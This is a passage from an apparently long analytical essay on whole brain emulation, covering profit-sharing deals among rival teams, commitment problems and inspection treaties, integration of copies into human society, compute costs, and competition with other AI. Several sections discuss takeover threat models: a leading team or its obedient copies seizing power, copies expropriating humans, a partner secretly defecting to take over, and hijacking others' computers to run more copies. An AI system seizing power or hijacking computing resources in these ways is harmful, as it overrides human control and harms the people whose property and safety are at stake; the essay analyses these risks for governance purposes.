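Whoever owned the first emulations' files and computers could keep most of what the copies earned. Rivals, investors and governments could agree to divide those earnings before anyone had succeeded, or bargain with the winner afterwards. In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead of the others. He included "sharing deals", in which firms own large shares in each other or form a cooperative, because a firm minds losing less if it owns part of the winner. Yudkowsky added binding agreements to divide the proceeds of a risky venture. The main possibilities are these:

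| Deal | Who gives what to whom | What the giver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold before success | Each team sells parts of itself to its rivals and the public | Money now, or part of the prize if a rival wins |
| Licences | The winner lets rivals use its cell models or run its emulations | Fees, and rivals with less reason to attack |
| Joint project | Several teams or states contribute money, staff and computers | An agreed share of one larger project |
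| Pooled scans | Each team gives the others its scans of volunteers | The use of everyone else's templates |
| Taxes on copies | Copies or their owners pay a government, which pays people who lost wages | Permission to go on copying |
| Open publication | A team gives its cell models and software to everyone | Other people's corrections and improvements |

Suppose five teams are equally likely to win a prize worth 100. Each team keeps 40% of its own shares and swaps 15% with each of the other four. The winner then gets 40 and every loser gets 15. A team gets 20 on average with or without the swap, but winning is now worth only 25 more than losing, instead of 100 more. The teams therefore have less reason to take risks with safety. They also have less reason to work hard, since a team that does very little still gets 15 if another team wins.

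Competition law might hinder such deals. Hanson's list includes antitrust action, which can stop a few firms from winning too much, but also laws that prevent competitors from sharing information and standards. A government that wanted the teams to own parts of each other might have to exempt them from its competition laws.

Pooling scans would reduce the power of any one clan. If five teams each scanned two people and shared the files, every team would have ten templates. A strike by one clan would do less damage, and no single team would control the only scan of a good lawyer. But five organisations would hold each person's file, and any of them could mistreat the copies or lose the file to thieves. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves might need only one stolen file to make millions of copies of a person and torture them into working.

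### Why a promise may not hold

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree on its likely result beforehand. In his example, two sides are dividing $100, and a war would cost each side $20 and give it an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each side, so any peaceful split that gives both more than $30 is better.

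The same reasoning applies to a lead project and a coalition of its rivals. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the project would win a contest with probability 0.6, and a contest would cost each side 10. The contest could be a war between the states behind the teams, but it could also be sabotage or an attempt to seize the project's computers. The project can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from it, and the rivals 40 − 10 = 30. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the project between 50 and 70. In general, if the prize counts as 1, the project's share can lie anywhere between

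*p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂

where *p* is its chance of winning, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of a contest to the project and its rivals.

Suppose the two sides agree that the project gets 60 and the rivals get 40. The project then uses its emulations to improve its technology and defences until it would have a 90% chance of winning a contest.

| | Project's chance is 0.6 | Project's chance is 0.9 |
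|---|---|---|
| Project expects from a contest | 50 | 80 |
| Rivals expect from a contest | 30 | 0 |
| Project's share in splits that both prefer | 50 to 70 | 80 to 100 |

The project could now get 80 by fighting, so it has a reason to break the agreement unless the rivals give up at least half of their 40. The rivals can foresee this. If they wait, they can count on at most 20, but they can expect 30 if they fight today. They may therefore attack right away, even though both sides would have preferred the original split and the project may have meant to keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

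The danger depends on how much the balance of power changes. If the project's chance rose only to 0.8, it could get 70 by fighting, which would still leave the rivals the 30 they can expect today. In this example, the rivals have a reason to attack early only if the project's chance rises by more than 0.2, the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of war to the same mechanism and concluded that large, rapid shifts in power may cause bargaining to break down. A slow shift is less dangerous when the prize is an annual income, because the two sides can adjust the split each year. A late breakthrough in cell models might leave no time to adjust it.

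Shulman described the same problem for lenders. He wrote that a firm could offer investors "absurdly high interest rates" to fund rapid improvements to its emulations. But if it succeeded, its creditors might no longer be able to make it pay through the courts, and "would need to rely on the honor of the debtor". Shareholders would be in the same position, since a 15% stake in the winner is worth something only if the winner still obeys the courts.

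Hanson had already told Shulman that wars often result when people expect and plan for them. The example partly supports him. Suppose the rivals believe they would get nothing if the project broke its promise. Waiting for their 40 is then better than fighting for 30 only if they think the project is more than 75% likely to keep its word. Careless talk about total war could push their estimate below 75% and lead them to attack, even if the project intended to keep the deal.

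But even after talks, the project would still gain 20 by breaking its promise. Shulman said that an unstable race for such a technology required either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leading developer's motives, and he preferred treaties. He was right, because rivals can reasonably trust the leader only if something makes cheating difficult or unprofitable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of war before anyone succeeds.

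Secrecy could prevent a deal even if the balance of power were stable. Suppose the project thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while its rivals put its chance at 0.4. The project would demand at least 70 and the rivals at least 50, which together are more than the whole prize. Fearon pointed out that rational opponents should realise there is only one true probability. But both sides gain by exaggerating their strength, and outsiders would find it hard to check how good a team's cell models were.

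The prize must also be divisible. Money usually makes this possible, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Fearon also cites Mafia families who avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. Profits from emulations would be as easy to divide as any others, but control of an army of copies would be much harder to divide, and no government is likely to accept a lottery for it.

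### What would make cheating harder?

The project could pay part of the rivals' share in advance. In the example, the rivals expect 30 of the 100 from fighting and could still count on roughly 19 later, so they would have no reason to attack if the project first handed over about 11 in a form it could not take back. But most of the prize does not exist until the emulations start earning, so early on a project has little to hand over except its technology.

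A licence may be more reliable than a promise of money, because once the rivals have the cell models and a working emulation, the project cannot take them back, and its advantage in a contest shrinks. If the licence kept the project's chance of winning at or below 0.7, the project would gain nothing by breaking the 60–40 split.

The project might still keep its best work to itself. Yudkowsky objected that a leader who published its methods would have to trust every partner not to be hiding a trick for running emulations ten times faster. He also described how a member could follow everyone else's open progress while building private advantages, then leave the agreement and take over.

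A joint project makes this kind of cheating harder, because the partners' staff work in the same laboratories and see the same results. States with separate projects would need inspectors. Inspectors could count microscopes and large computing centres fairly easily, but the decisive advance in cell models might exist only in a few files. Yudkowsky, writing about AI in general, mentioned agreements enforced by continuous monitoring or by examining source code. Emulation projects would have to allow something similar, and armed forces would probably resist it. Shulman later proposed joint teams of copied inspectors, but they could not help early on, because nobody can copy an inspector until a project has succeeded.

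It would also help if both sides had more to lose from a contest. If each lost 25 by fighting instead of 10, both would prefer any split between 35 and 85 to a contest. Even after its chance of winning had risen to 0.9, the project could expect only 65 from fighting, so it would have little reason to break a promise that gave it 60. Hanson hoped that emulation firms would let themselves become interdependent because they expected other firms to do the same. A project that bought its chips from one rival and its electricity from another would lose a lot by fighting them, but it would have good reason to replace those suppliers as soon as it could.

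### Hanson's case that almost everyone could gain

A lawyer who has lost her job to a copy can't threaten the lead project the way its rivals can, so she needs either investments or help from a government. In 1994 Hanson argued that both could work. He expected emulations to lower wages but raise total wealth, so almost everyone could end up better off.

Hanson preferred to share the gains through ownership. If most people who are not emulated held a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, and the emulations spent much of their wages repaying those loans, the return on the assets could more than replace people's lost wages. They could then stop working and still get richer. To discourage emulations from defaulting, lenders could refuse credit to anyone whose copies had deliberately failed to repay. Hanson advised his readers to diversify their investments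 and look for ways to exchange part of their future wages for other assets, or to consider saving more if they could not do this.

Diversifying does little for people who own little to begin with. Suppose a worker's future wages are worth $1 million today and she has $200,000 in savings. If emulations reduce the value of her wages by 90% and triple the value of her savings, her total falls from $1.2 million to $700,000. Her savings would have to grow 5.5-fold for her to break even. Someone who starts with $1 million of each would gain $1.1 million, while someone with no savings would lose 90% of the value of their future wages. The poorer half of the world's people own only a few per cent of its wealth, so diversifying what they have would hardly protect them.

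Selling a share of their future wages could help people without savings, but only if they did it early, because an investor who expects wages to fall by 90% will pay very little. Hanson worried that people might choose not to diversify and later demand that politicians fix the mistake. He noted that tax laws already encouraged people to put too much money into property.

If politicians had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax emulations and copying, not ban them, and pay the money to people who would otherwise lose. Wealth would grow more slowly than with untaxed emulations, but faster than with no emulations. For example, a tax of $2,000 a year on each of a billion copies would raise $2 trillion a year. That is only $250 for each of the world's eight billion people, but $40,000 for each of 50 million people who had lost their jobs. The government would have to work out who those people were,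 and Hanson admitted that political systems had often failed to find such deals.

The tax might also be collected in the wrong country. If copies running in the United States replaced accountants in India, the American government would receive the revenue and have little political reason to send it abroad. A tax treaty could deal with this, but countries hoping to attract the computers would be tempted not to sign.

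Another difficulty, which Hanson mentioned in a footnote, is that if each copy counts as a person, the tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich. Competition would keep the copies' pay close to their costs, so much of the tax's effect would probably be to raise prices and reduce the number of copies. Even so, copies who could vote might object to supporting humans who lived far better than they did. Hanson thought especially heavy taxes on emulations would be unwise because they might encourage a revolt.

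### Would the copies respect human property?

To reduce the danger of revolt, Hanson wanted emulations to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and lend through the same institutions. He pointed out that short people could try to kill all the tall people tonight, but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. They also know that blond people might be next, and nobody could say where the killing would end. He argued that violence is more common between less integrated groups, such as neighbouring nations, or masters and slaves. Sending emulations off to space or the sea, or treating them as property, would therefore make conflict more likely.

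This is good advice, but the comparison with short people is too comforting. Unlike short people, the copies would share a childhood and work a thousand times faster than everyone else. Replying to similar arguments in 2008, Shulman said that most genocides of the previous century had involved the murder and expropriation of an unusually prosperous minority. Humans living on the earnings of a much larger population of poor copies would be such a minority. Integration does not always protect such a minority either; it did not protect German Jews, who were well integrated in 1930.

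Shulman thought that self-interest would restrain the copies less than it restrains most rulers today. A government usually gains by trading with a group or taxing it, but it has less to gain from people whose work is worth less than the cost of keeping them alive. Even a peaceful and fair-minded redistribution could be disastrous for humans. If an equal split of all income gave everyone $12,000, that would cover the $10,000 a copy needed for its computer but not the $30,000 a human needed to live.

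Hanson could answer that copies would also own property and lend money, so they would have reason to protect creditors. That should help human creditors as long as courts treated claims by humans and copies alike. A large clan might still cancel only the debts owed to humans, as governments have sometimes done with foreign creditors.

Shulman's strongest objection is that humans could keep their wealth in Hanson's scenario only if someone could keep the emulations obedient, and whoever could do that could also use them to take over the world. Making the copies less dangerous through stricter control would therefore make their controller more dangerous. A tax or a share certificate cannot settle who may command the copies, so an agreement to share the gains must also include rules for that.

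### Open publication and computer security

Open publication would leave the first team with less power to misuse. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that openness would make emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they cannot.

An emulation can work wherever there is a suitable computer. If computers are secure, a team can run only as many copies as it can pay for. Publishing the software then lets rivals catch up, with each still limited by its own budget. If computers are easy to hijack, a small group with the same software could run copies on other people's machines and use those copies to help hijack more. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore expected emulation to be comparatively safe if owners could enforce property rights in computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if they could not.

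In 2014, they pointed to arguments that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software. Emulation itself could change whether computers can be secured, because a thousand fast copies of a good security expert could repair a great deal of software or break into it.

The lead project may benefit most from security without openness, because rivals could not steal the emulation and the project would not have to share it. Better computer security would protect the public from hijacked machines, but it might also lengthen the first team's lead. Governments that pay for the security should probably ask for some openness in return.

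A team could publish its cell models and scanning techniques without releasing any emulations. This would help other teams catch up, though they would still need a scan of their own. Releasing a finished emulation would remove that need, but anyone could then run the scanned person and do as they liked with her. She might agree to that, as Hanson imagined some "open source" emulations doing, but most people would presumably refuse.

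### Which deals have to come first?

Deals between rivals are easiest while nobody knows who will win. In the earlier example, five equal teams could swap shares without any of them expecting to lose by it. If one team came to believe it had a 60% chance of winning, it would expect 60 without the swap and only 30 with it, so it would refuse to sign. Share swaps, joint projects and agreements to pool the first scans therefore have to come before a clear leader emerges, which may be years before the first emulation.

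Treaties have the same problem. Hanson observed that a large new technology gives hope to whoever is behind in a conflict and worries whoever is ahead. Today's strongest states may therefore have the most reason to want a treaty on emulation, and their challengers the least. Inspectors also need to start early, so that they can count the microscopes, scans and computers before anyone has a reason to hide them.

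Teams can agree on licences a little later. The winner might sell them once it expected a rival to catch up within a year or so, since its monopoly would soon be worth nothing anyway. But by then a licence would do little to limit the winner's power. Rivals who want one sooner would have to secure a binding option before any team succeeds. For example, each participating team could regularly deposit its latest cell models with a neutral body, which would release them to all the participating teams when one succeeded.

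Governments can set the rate of a tax on copies after emulation succeeds, when they know how many jobs have been lost and how much the copies earn. They should establish the right to tax earlier, while the lead project still needs their permission to operate and before its owners become the richest people in the country. Most rules on integration can also wait, but the first copies need some basic legal protection from the day they start working, because that is when owning them would be most profitable.

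Nobody can take back published research, so if it is unclear whether computers can be secured, that is a reason to delay publishing the most dangerous parts. The risk is that a team that promises to publish them after it has won will have much less reason to do so by then.

### What emulation groups have promised

Emulation groups share research openly. Zanichelli and colleagues published all the figures and 24 datasets from their 2025 report, along with a calculator for estimating the cost of an emulation project. Eon Systems put the code for its fly-brain model on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company gave up little by doing so, since the underlying model was already public. It hopes to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human, and what it publishes then will reveal more about its willingness to share.

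Eon's leaders have at least raised the question of who benefits. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026) wrote that the biggest question about superintelligence was what form it would take and "who gets to participate in it". He presented uploading as a better option than leaving the technology to a few AI laboratories, and said that people who build emulations have to care about the beings they create. The announcement includes no promise to share profits, scans or technology. Eon Systems lists Hanson and Sandberg as advisers, so it can easily consult people who have thought about such promises.

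The company is also a public benefit corporation, as Nemitz (2026) indicates in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*. Its directors therefore have to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, which gives them some freedom to share the gains but doesn't require them to give rivals or the public any particular part.

Thirty researchers, including Hanson, Andregg and Zanichelli, met near Oxford in May 2023 to discuss how to speed up emulation and whether doing so would be safe. Their aims included assessing the strategic and ethical problems, and Sandberg urged them to consider ethics and security early. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the participants then voted to give a total of $6,000 to three projects, none of which was about dividing the gains. The projects were a survey of scanning methods,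 a plan to emulate a very simple set of neurons, and a map of ways brain–computer interfaces might help with AI safety.

The nearest official proposal concerns brain data in general. In September 2026, a European Union ethics group recommended stronger legal protection for such data and more public-interest oversight of the infrastructure that combines neuroscience with AI (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). These rules could affect who may keep or copy a scan, but they would not decide who receives the wages of an emulation made from it.

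No emulation group appears to have publicly committed itself to share its profits, license a finished emulation to rivals or pool its scans. This is unsurprising, because human emulation is probably decades away. A commitment made now would cost very little, but it would be hard to write, because a contract that takes effect when somebody succeeds has to define success. In March 2026, Eon's fly would have met a loose definition and failed a strict one. Soon afterwards, Carboncopies Foundation's *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and tests for specific emulation goals. The foundation wanted these in order to protect the field's scientific reputation, but lawyers drafting a sharing agreement would need them too.

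## Would emulations be cheap enough to compete, and would other AI come first?

A deal to share the profits from emulation is worth something only if emulations can do people's work for less than people charge. In most of the examples so far, a copy costs about $10,000 a year to run. On 2026 chips, a detailed emulation would cost roughly $40,000 an hour. It would also have to compete with other AI, which runs on the same chips for a tiny fraction of that price.

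### The computing behind one emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, an operation being one addition or multiplication. The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the question by calculating the computing power two specific models would need. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single voltage that rises with each input, leaks away, and resets when the neuron fires. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five linked segments with their own ion channels, and its synapses weaken with heavy use and then recover. A fully realistic neuron might need hundreds of segments, so even the detailed model doesn't set an upper limit.

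The detailed model moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. One second of brain time takes about 3.45 million operations for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total is

(8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) + (1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

and the synapses account for 98% of it. The usual yardstick for AI computing is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on work of this kind. (It is much faster at multiplying large tables of numbers, but that helps AI models and not brain models.) Running the brain at natural speed would therefore take about 200,000 H100s.

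Fetching data from memory would be a worse problem. The chips would have to read about 16 bytes per synapse 10,000 times a second, or 27 exabytes a second in all. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take nine million chips, or 900,000 if careful programming avoided nine reads out of ten.

Nearly all of these updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so no spike reaches a given synapse in more than 99.9% of the steps. Between spikes, each of the synapse's variables decays exponentially, from *x* to *x*e^(−*t*/τ) after a time *t*, where τ sets how fast it decays. A program can therefore ignore the synapse until a spike arrives and then calculate all the decay at once, which takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, that is 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

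The saving for the whole brain is smaller because the voltages inside neurons change constantly and still need updating at every step. At one spike a second, the total falls about 44-fold. The real saving might be 20- to 35-fold, because graphics chips are bad at such scattered work and must pass spikes to one another.

Memory then becomes the limit. A spike could reach any synapse at any moment, so the chips must keep the state of all 170 trillion in fast memory, including the idle ones. Neither of the two reference models can form lasting memories, and adding the plasticity they would need roughly doubles the data per synapse. Storing some numbers less precisely saves about a third, which leaves 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need over 40,000 of them, although about 5,000 could do the arithmetic. It would need fewer chips if it worked without its weakest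 synapses. The table uses a rental price of $2 an hour per chip and rounds the results.

| Synapses kept | Memory | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Without many of the weakest | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Only the strongest | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Schons also estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 chips, though with the simplest possible neurons. The two figures are close because both depend mainly on storing the synapses, and using simpler neurons does not reduce the number of synapses.

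### How fast, and how many?

For $40,000 an hour, the emulation might run at up to five times natural speed. Each of the 20,000 chips would simulate 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times natural speed, each step would have to finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange spikes. At ten times, the limit would be 10 microseconds, too short even for the update. Adding chips would raise the maximum speed somewhat, but it would cost more.

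Even natural speed would be a large improvement on what anyone has achieved. Schons blames the slowness of the Fudan simulation mainly on chips waiting for messages from one another. An earlier Japanese simulation of 68 billion neurons in the cerebellum used 82,944 processors and ran 578 times slower than real time.

Hanson expects a typical emulated office worker to run at 1,000 times natural speed. Each step of the emulation would then last a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so a signal could not cross a large computer hall within one step. A lower speed limit would also reduce the advantage of the first person scanned. At five times natural speed, Anna's head start on Tom would be five years of practice instead of a century.

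The number of chips limits the copies even more severely. One set of projections gives the world the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 and 100 million at the end of 2027:

| End of year | H100-equivalents | Emulations if they used every chip | Emulations on 1% of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

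The first row looks about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which adds up sales by the main manufacturers, counted the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. But Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by their speed at arithmetic. A new chip with twice the speed and the same memory counts as two H100s but can hold only as much of a brain as one, so all these counts are rough.

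A single company would have far fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in 2025, enough for 85 emulations if it used them for nothing else. Running the 5,000 emulated researchers in the earlier illustration of Shulman's model would require every AI chip in the world at the end of 2027.

The older scenarios involve billions or trillions of copies. One billion would need 20 trillion H100s, or 200,000 times the projected stock for 2027. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that existing AI chips draw over 10 gigawatts in total. At the same power per H100 equivalent, one emulation would use about 13 megawatts, and a billion would use several hundred times as much energy as humanity does now. Running billions of emulations would therefore require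 making each one far more efficient.

An experienced professional costs an employer about $200 an hour. An emulation running at natural speed would have to become 200 times cheaper to match that. At five times natural speed, an hour of its work would cost $8,000, so it would have to become 40 times cheaper. To reach the $10,000 a year in the earlier examples, or $5 per working hour, it would have to become 1,600 times cheaper at the faster speed and 8,000 times cheaper at natural speed.

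### What could lower the cost?

These are 2026 prices, and on Schons's optimistic schedule nobody will have a human emulation to run before the late 2040s. If computing halved in price every two years, $40,000 would fall to about $40 in 20 years. But memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. The American supercomputer El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading machine from 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the speed of reading from memory has grown 1.6-fold every two years. If the cost of memory fell only that fast, an hour would still cost about $360 after 20 years. An emulation running at five times natural speed would do five hours of work in that hour, at about $70 each.

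Better chips could well make emulations cheaper than human professionals by the time anyone can build one. The same chips would also make other AI cheaper, so they would do much less to help emulations compete with it.

Simpler neuron models would save less money than one might expect, because they would reduce the arithmetic but not the memory needed to store the synapses. The main gain would be speed, since updating the neurons is what prevents the detailed model from running ten times faster than real time.

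Dropping the weakest 50 to 90% of synapses would help more, cutting the memory needed 2- to 10-fold, because synapses vary widely in strength. Nobody has tested this in a detailed model of a brain. If some of a lawyer's knowledge is in her weak synapses, her emulation would lose knowledge that her employer is paying for.

Engineers could also build chips designed for brain models, with memory and processing side by side. Intel's Hala Point machine has over 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would match the number of neurons in a human brain, but matching the synapses would take 1,300. These chips save work by computing only when a spike arrives, which suits simple neuron models better than detailed ones whose voltages change continuously.

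The largest savings might come from distillation, training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could record the spikes going in and out of each region and train a cheap replacement for it. If it doesn't, they would have to train on the emulation's behaviour, which contains much less information. A distilled copy could probably learn what Anna would say in the next few seconds. To learn how her opinions change over years, it might need years of examples, and emulating one year of her life would cost $70 million even at five times natural speed.

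A distilled copy might also be only a simulation, in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, and make up an answer about any memory that never came up in training.

### Why Carlsmith's figure is so much lower

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. The detailed emulation needs hundreds of times more, even when it skips idle synapses. Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and saw less than a 10% chance that the tasks need more than 10²¹.

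He spoke to more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusted most adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to reproduce what it can do. Another scales up from a part that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, to the whole brain. He gave this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.

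Fifteen H100s could do 10¹⁵ operations a second for about $30 an hour, which is less than most professionals earn. But Carlsmith assumed there would be enough memory, and warned that his figures do not show which real computers would be adequate. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, about one-eighteenth of a bit for each synapse in a human brain.

An AI system might manage with that, because it does not have to store anybody's synapses, but an emulation of a particular lawyer probably could not. Carlsmith describes how the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needed 10,000 terabytes to store the connections in a brain simulation. He did not have that much, so his program regenerated the connections at every step. This works only for wiring that follows a rule, and wiring shaped by a lifetime of experience does not. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore more encouraging for people who build other AI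 than for people who build emulations.

### The case that other AI arrives first

Hanson wrote *Tyler Says Never Ems* in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that emulations would ever dominate the economy. Hanson expected them "within roughly a century or so" and wrote that most neuroscientists, if asked, would agree that brain cells will eventually be modelled. One reader accepted this but expected employers to get expertise into computers by training networks before they could do it by scanning experts. Companies were already training networks profitably, the reader argued, while scanning required a whole new technology.

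So far, other AI is ahead of emulation. By late 2026, the leading AI models often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while the most advanced emulations were of flies and worms.

AI could still take decades to master every kind of office work, which would give emulation time to catch up. But some people who have compared the two technologies expect human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even 20 years would be earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

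AI could also shrink the market for emulations without being better at everything. If it could do 90% of office jobs more cheaply, the first templates would be competing for the other 10%. Schons's date is for a generic human brain, not a copy of a particular lawyer. *Digital people could make AI safer*, an online post otherwise favorable to the idea, gives emulations only a small chance of coming first.

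Human-level AI could then speed up emulation. It could trace neurons and design experiments almost without human help, but it would still have to wait for living tissue. An optimistic schedule looks like this:

| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cell models | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing on a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning, running and checking the brain, then correcting mistakes |
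| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Soaking, swelling and imaging the tissue |

The steps mostly have to be done in order. If simulations replaced many of the experiments and nothing went wrong, the project might take about six months and cost around $10 billion. It would more likely take over a year, and a careful team would probably want to emulate a monkey before killing a person. Emulation might therefore follow human-level AI by only a few years, but AI could take over the work in that time.

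The emulations would also be far more expensive than their competitors. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Suppose Anna takes three hours to write a 2,000-word memo. At five times natural speed, this would cost about $24,000. At $10 to $30 per million tokens (short pieces of text), an AI model would produce the same number of words for under ten cents. Even if it used a hundred times as many tokens to plan and check the memo, the memo would cost less than $10.

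Some of this gap should persist as both technologies improve. Much of what a brain does, such as keeping the body balanced, is of no use to an employer. Brains also evolved under the constraint that their cells must grow and feed themselves, so a faithful copy would reproduce compromises that AI designers can avoid.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks emulations could keep many jobs for a long time even if other software improves a great deal before they arrive. He argues that a new technology completely displaces an old one when it has roughly the same advantage everywhere, as air-conditioning does over thick walls in hot, rich places. The old one survives where needs vary and each technology comes in many forms, as when people still walk, build with wood and buy paper books. He puts mental work in this second group because the work is extremely varied, as are the minds and programs that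 do it.

Hanson thinks the one advantage computers have nearly everywhere is that their hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same. Emulation would remove that advantage by letting human minds run on the same hardware. He therefore expects emulations to win back many of the jobs people had lost to machines. He also believes the parts of a brain work together much more closely than the separate modules of ordinary software. Modules make programs quicker to write, but he thinks such programs become obsolete sooner.

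On this reasoning, he raised his estimate of the chance that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide to the future to 80%, up from at least 5%. He added that the book would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income. That share is now more than $10 trillion a year, so even a limited market could make the first team extremely rich.

Emulations and AI could have access to the same hardware, as this reply says, but an emulation could need far more of it. If an emulation takes 20,000 chips and an AI model takes 16, the emulation has to be worth over a thousand times as much per hour to compete. Hanson is right that emulations would also benefit from better chips, but the AI would still be much cheaper to run on any given type of chip.

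His argument also assumes that no single invention will produce software that can do almost any mental work. AI has not needed one, because many teams have gradually improved models that are already very general. The "old technology survives" argument is weaker against one system that can draft contracts, write programs and answer customers than against a thousand separate tools.

Other critics said that employers want specialists. A program that only drives, for example, would need much less computing than a chauffeur's emulation and would never get bored. The usual reply is that most jobs include dozens of small supporting tasks that somebody has to do, such as dealing with an angry customer. That was a good reason to prefer emulations to narrow software, but general AI systems can learn the supporting tasks too.

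Hanson's forecast applies to a period that starts when an emulation becomes as cheap as the median human worker. If AI has already pushed the price of most mental work far below human wages by then, an emulation as cheap as a person will still be too expensive to hire.

His point about variety does make it unlikely that AI will take every job at once. Jobs may last longest where customers want a human being, or one particular person. An audience may pay for a favourite singer, and a client may trust only the lawyer who has advised her for 20 years. These jobs could support some emulations, but there would hardly be enough demand for a billion copies of one singer.

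### What remains of a first team's power

If AI comes first, most of the economic advantage of being first with emulation disappears. A working emulation could still arrive suddenly, but it would change much less because employers would already have AI workers they could copy. They would have little reason to fill ordinary jobs with copies of the first person scanned, however cheap those copies were.

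The argument about a lead would then apply mainly to the owners of AI. They would control a workforce that could grow as fast as they could get chips, and they could use it to improve the next version, much as Shulman described. Sytsma's simulations of two rival economies already cover this case. An emulation company would have to outbid AI owners for chips, and those owners could probably build an emulation themselves if they wanted one.

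A ruler might still want emulations for loyalty rather than profit. Shulman imagined an army and police force made up of copies of one trusted person. At 2026 prices, running a thousand copies continuously would cost $350 billion a year and need 20 million H100s, more than the world had at the end of 2025. If chips became a thousand times cheaper, they would cost $350 million a year, which many governments could afford.

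However, a copy might not be as loyal as the person scanned. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a variation in a single gene can measurably affect how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity might resemble someone who has taken a drug for years, with the same memories but a different temperament. A ruler would have to trust that the copies were still loyal, and might find an AI system easier to inspect and test. Living guards with AI assistance would also be much cheaper.

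### If governments halted AI

The original argument would regain much of its force if governments agreed to stop developing more capable AI. Existing systems would presumably keep doing the jobs they could already do, but AI would not improve fast enough to take over the rest. Emulations could then compete for the remaining jobs mainly against humans.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is an online discussion of a plan for uploading people quickly that the researcher known as davidad presented at a Foresight Institute workshop. The participants, including Sandberg, discussed whether barcoding neurons would delay the plan. Supporters hope that copies of trusted people could help make AI safe, or could themselves become more capable while keeping human values. Critics answer that making somebody much more intelligent would change their brain far more than any drug does, so those values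 might not last.

The halt would have to last until the emulations were ready. If it began before AI could do much of the research, that might take 20 years or more. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, the halt would have about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If it began after human-level AI, which could help finish an emulation in 12 months, it might need to last only a year. With a 5% chance of collapse each month, it would have about a 54% chance of lasting that long. Spending an extra $100 million on emulation research beforehand might save nine days, which would raise the 54% by less than one percentage point.

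Emulation research could also undermine the halt. A team that had worked out how the brain learns, but could not yet emulate a person, might give AI developers the idea they were missing. The risk looks small in normal times, because recent AI has borrowed little from neuroscience. One rough estimate is that $100 million of emulation research would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner. But if the halt stopped most other AI research, neuroscience would matter much more as a source of new ideas.

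A halt might even create a hardware overhang. If it ended the training of new AI models when the world had 100 million H100s, many of those chips could be available when a late breakthrough in cell models came. The first team could then start hundreds or thousands of copies within days of its first success.

The team would probably need permission, though. Governments could enforce a halt only by tracking large groups of chips, and one emulation would need 20,000 chips. The inspectors Shulman wanted for a treaty on emulation would already be at work, and could insist on a sharing agreement before letting the copies run. Their control would weaken over time. If chips kept improving a thousandfold every 20 years, an emulation would eventually fit on about 20 of them, which a team could hide in an ordinary office.
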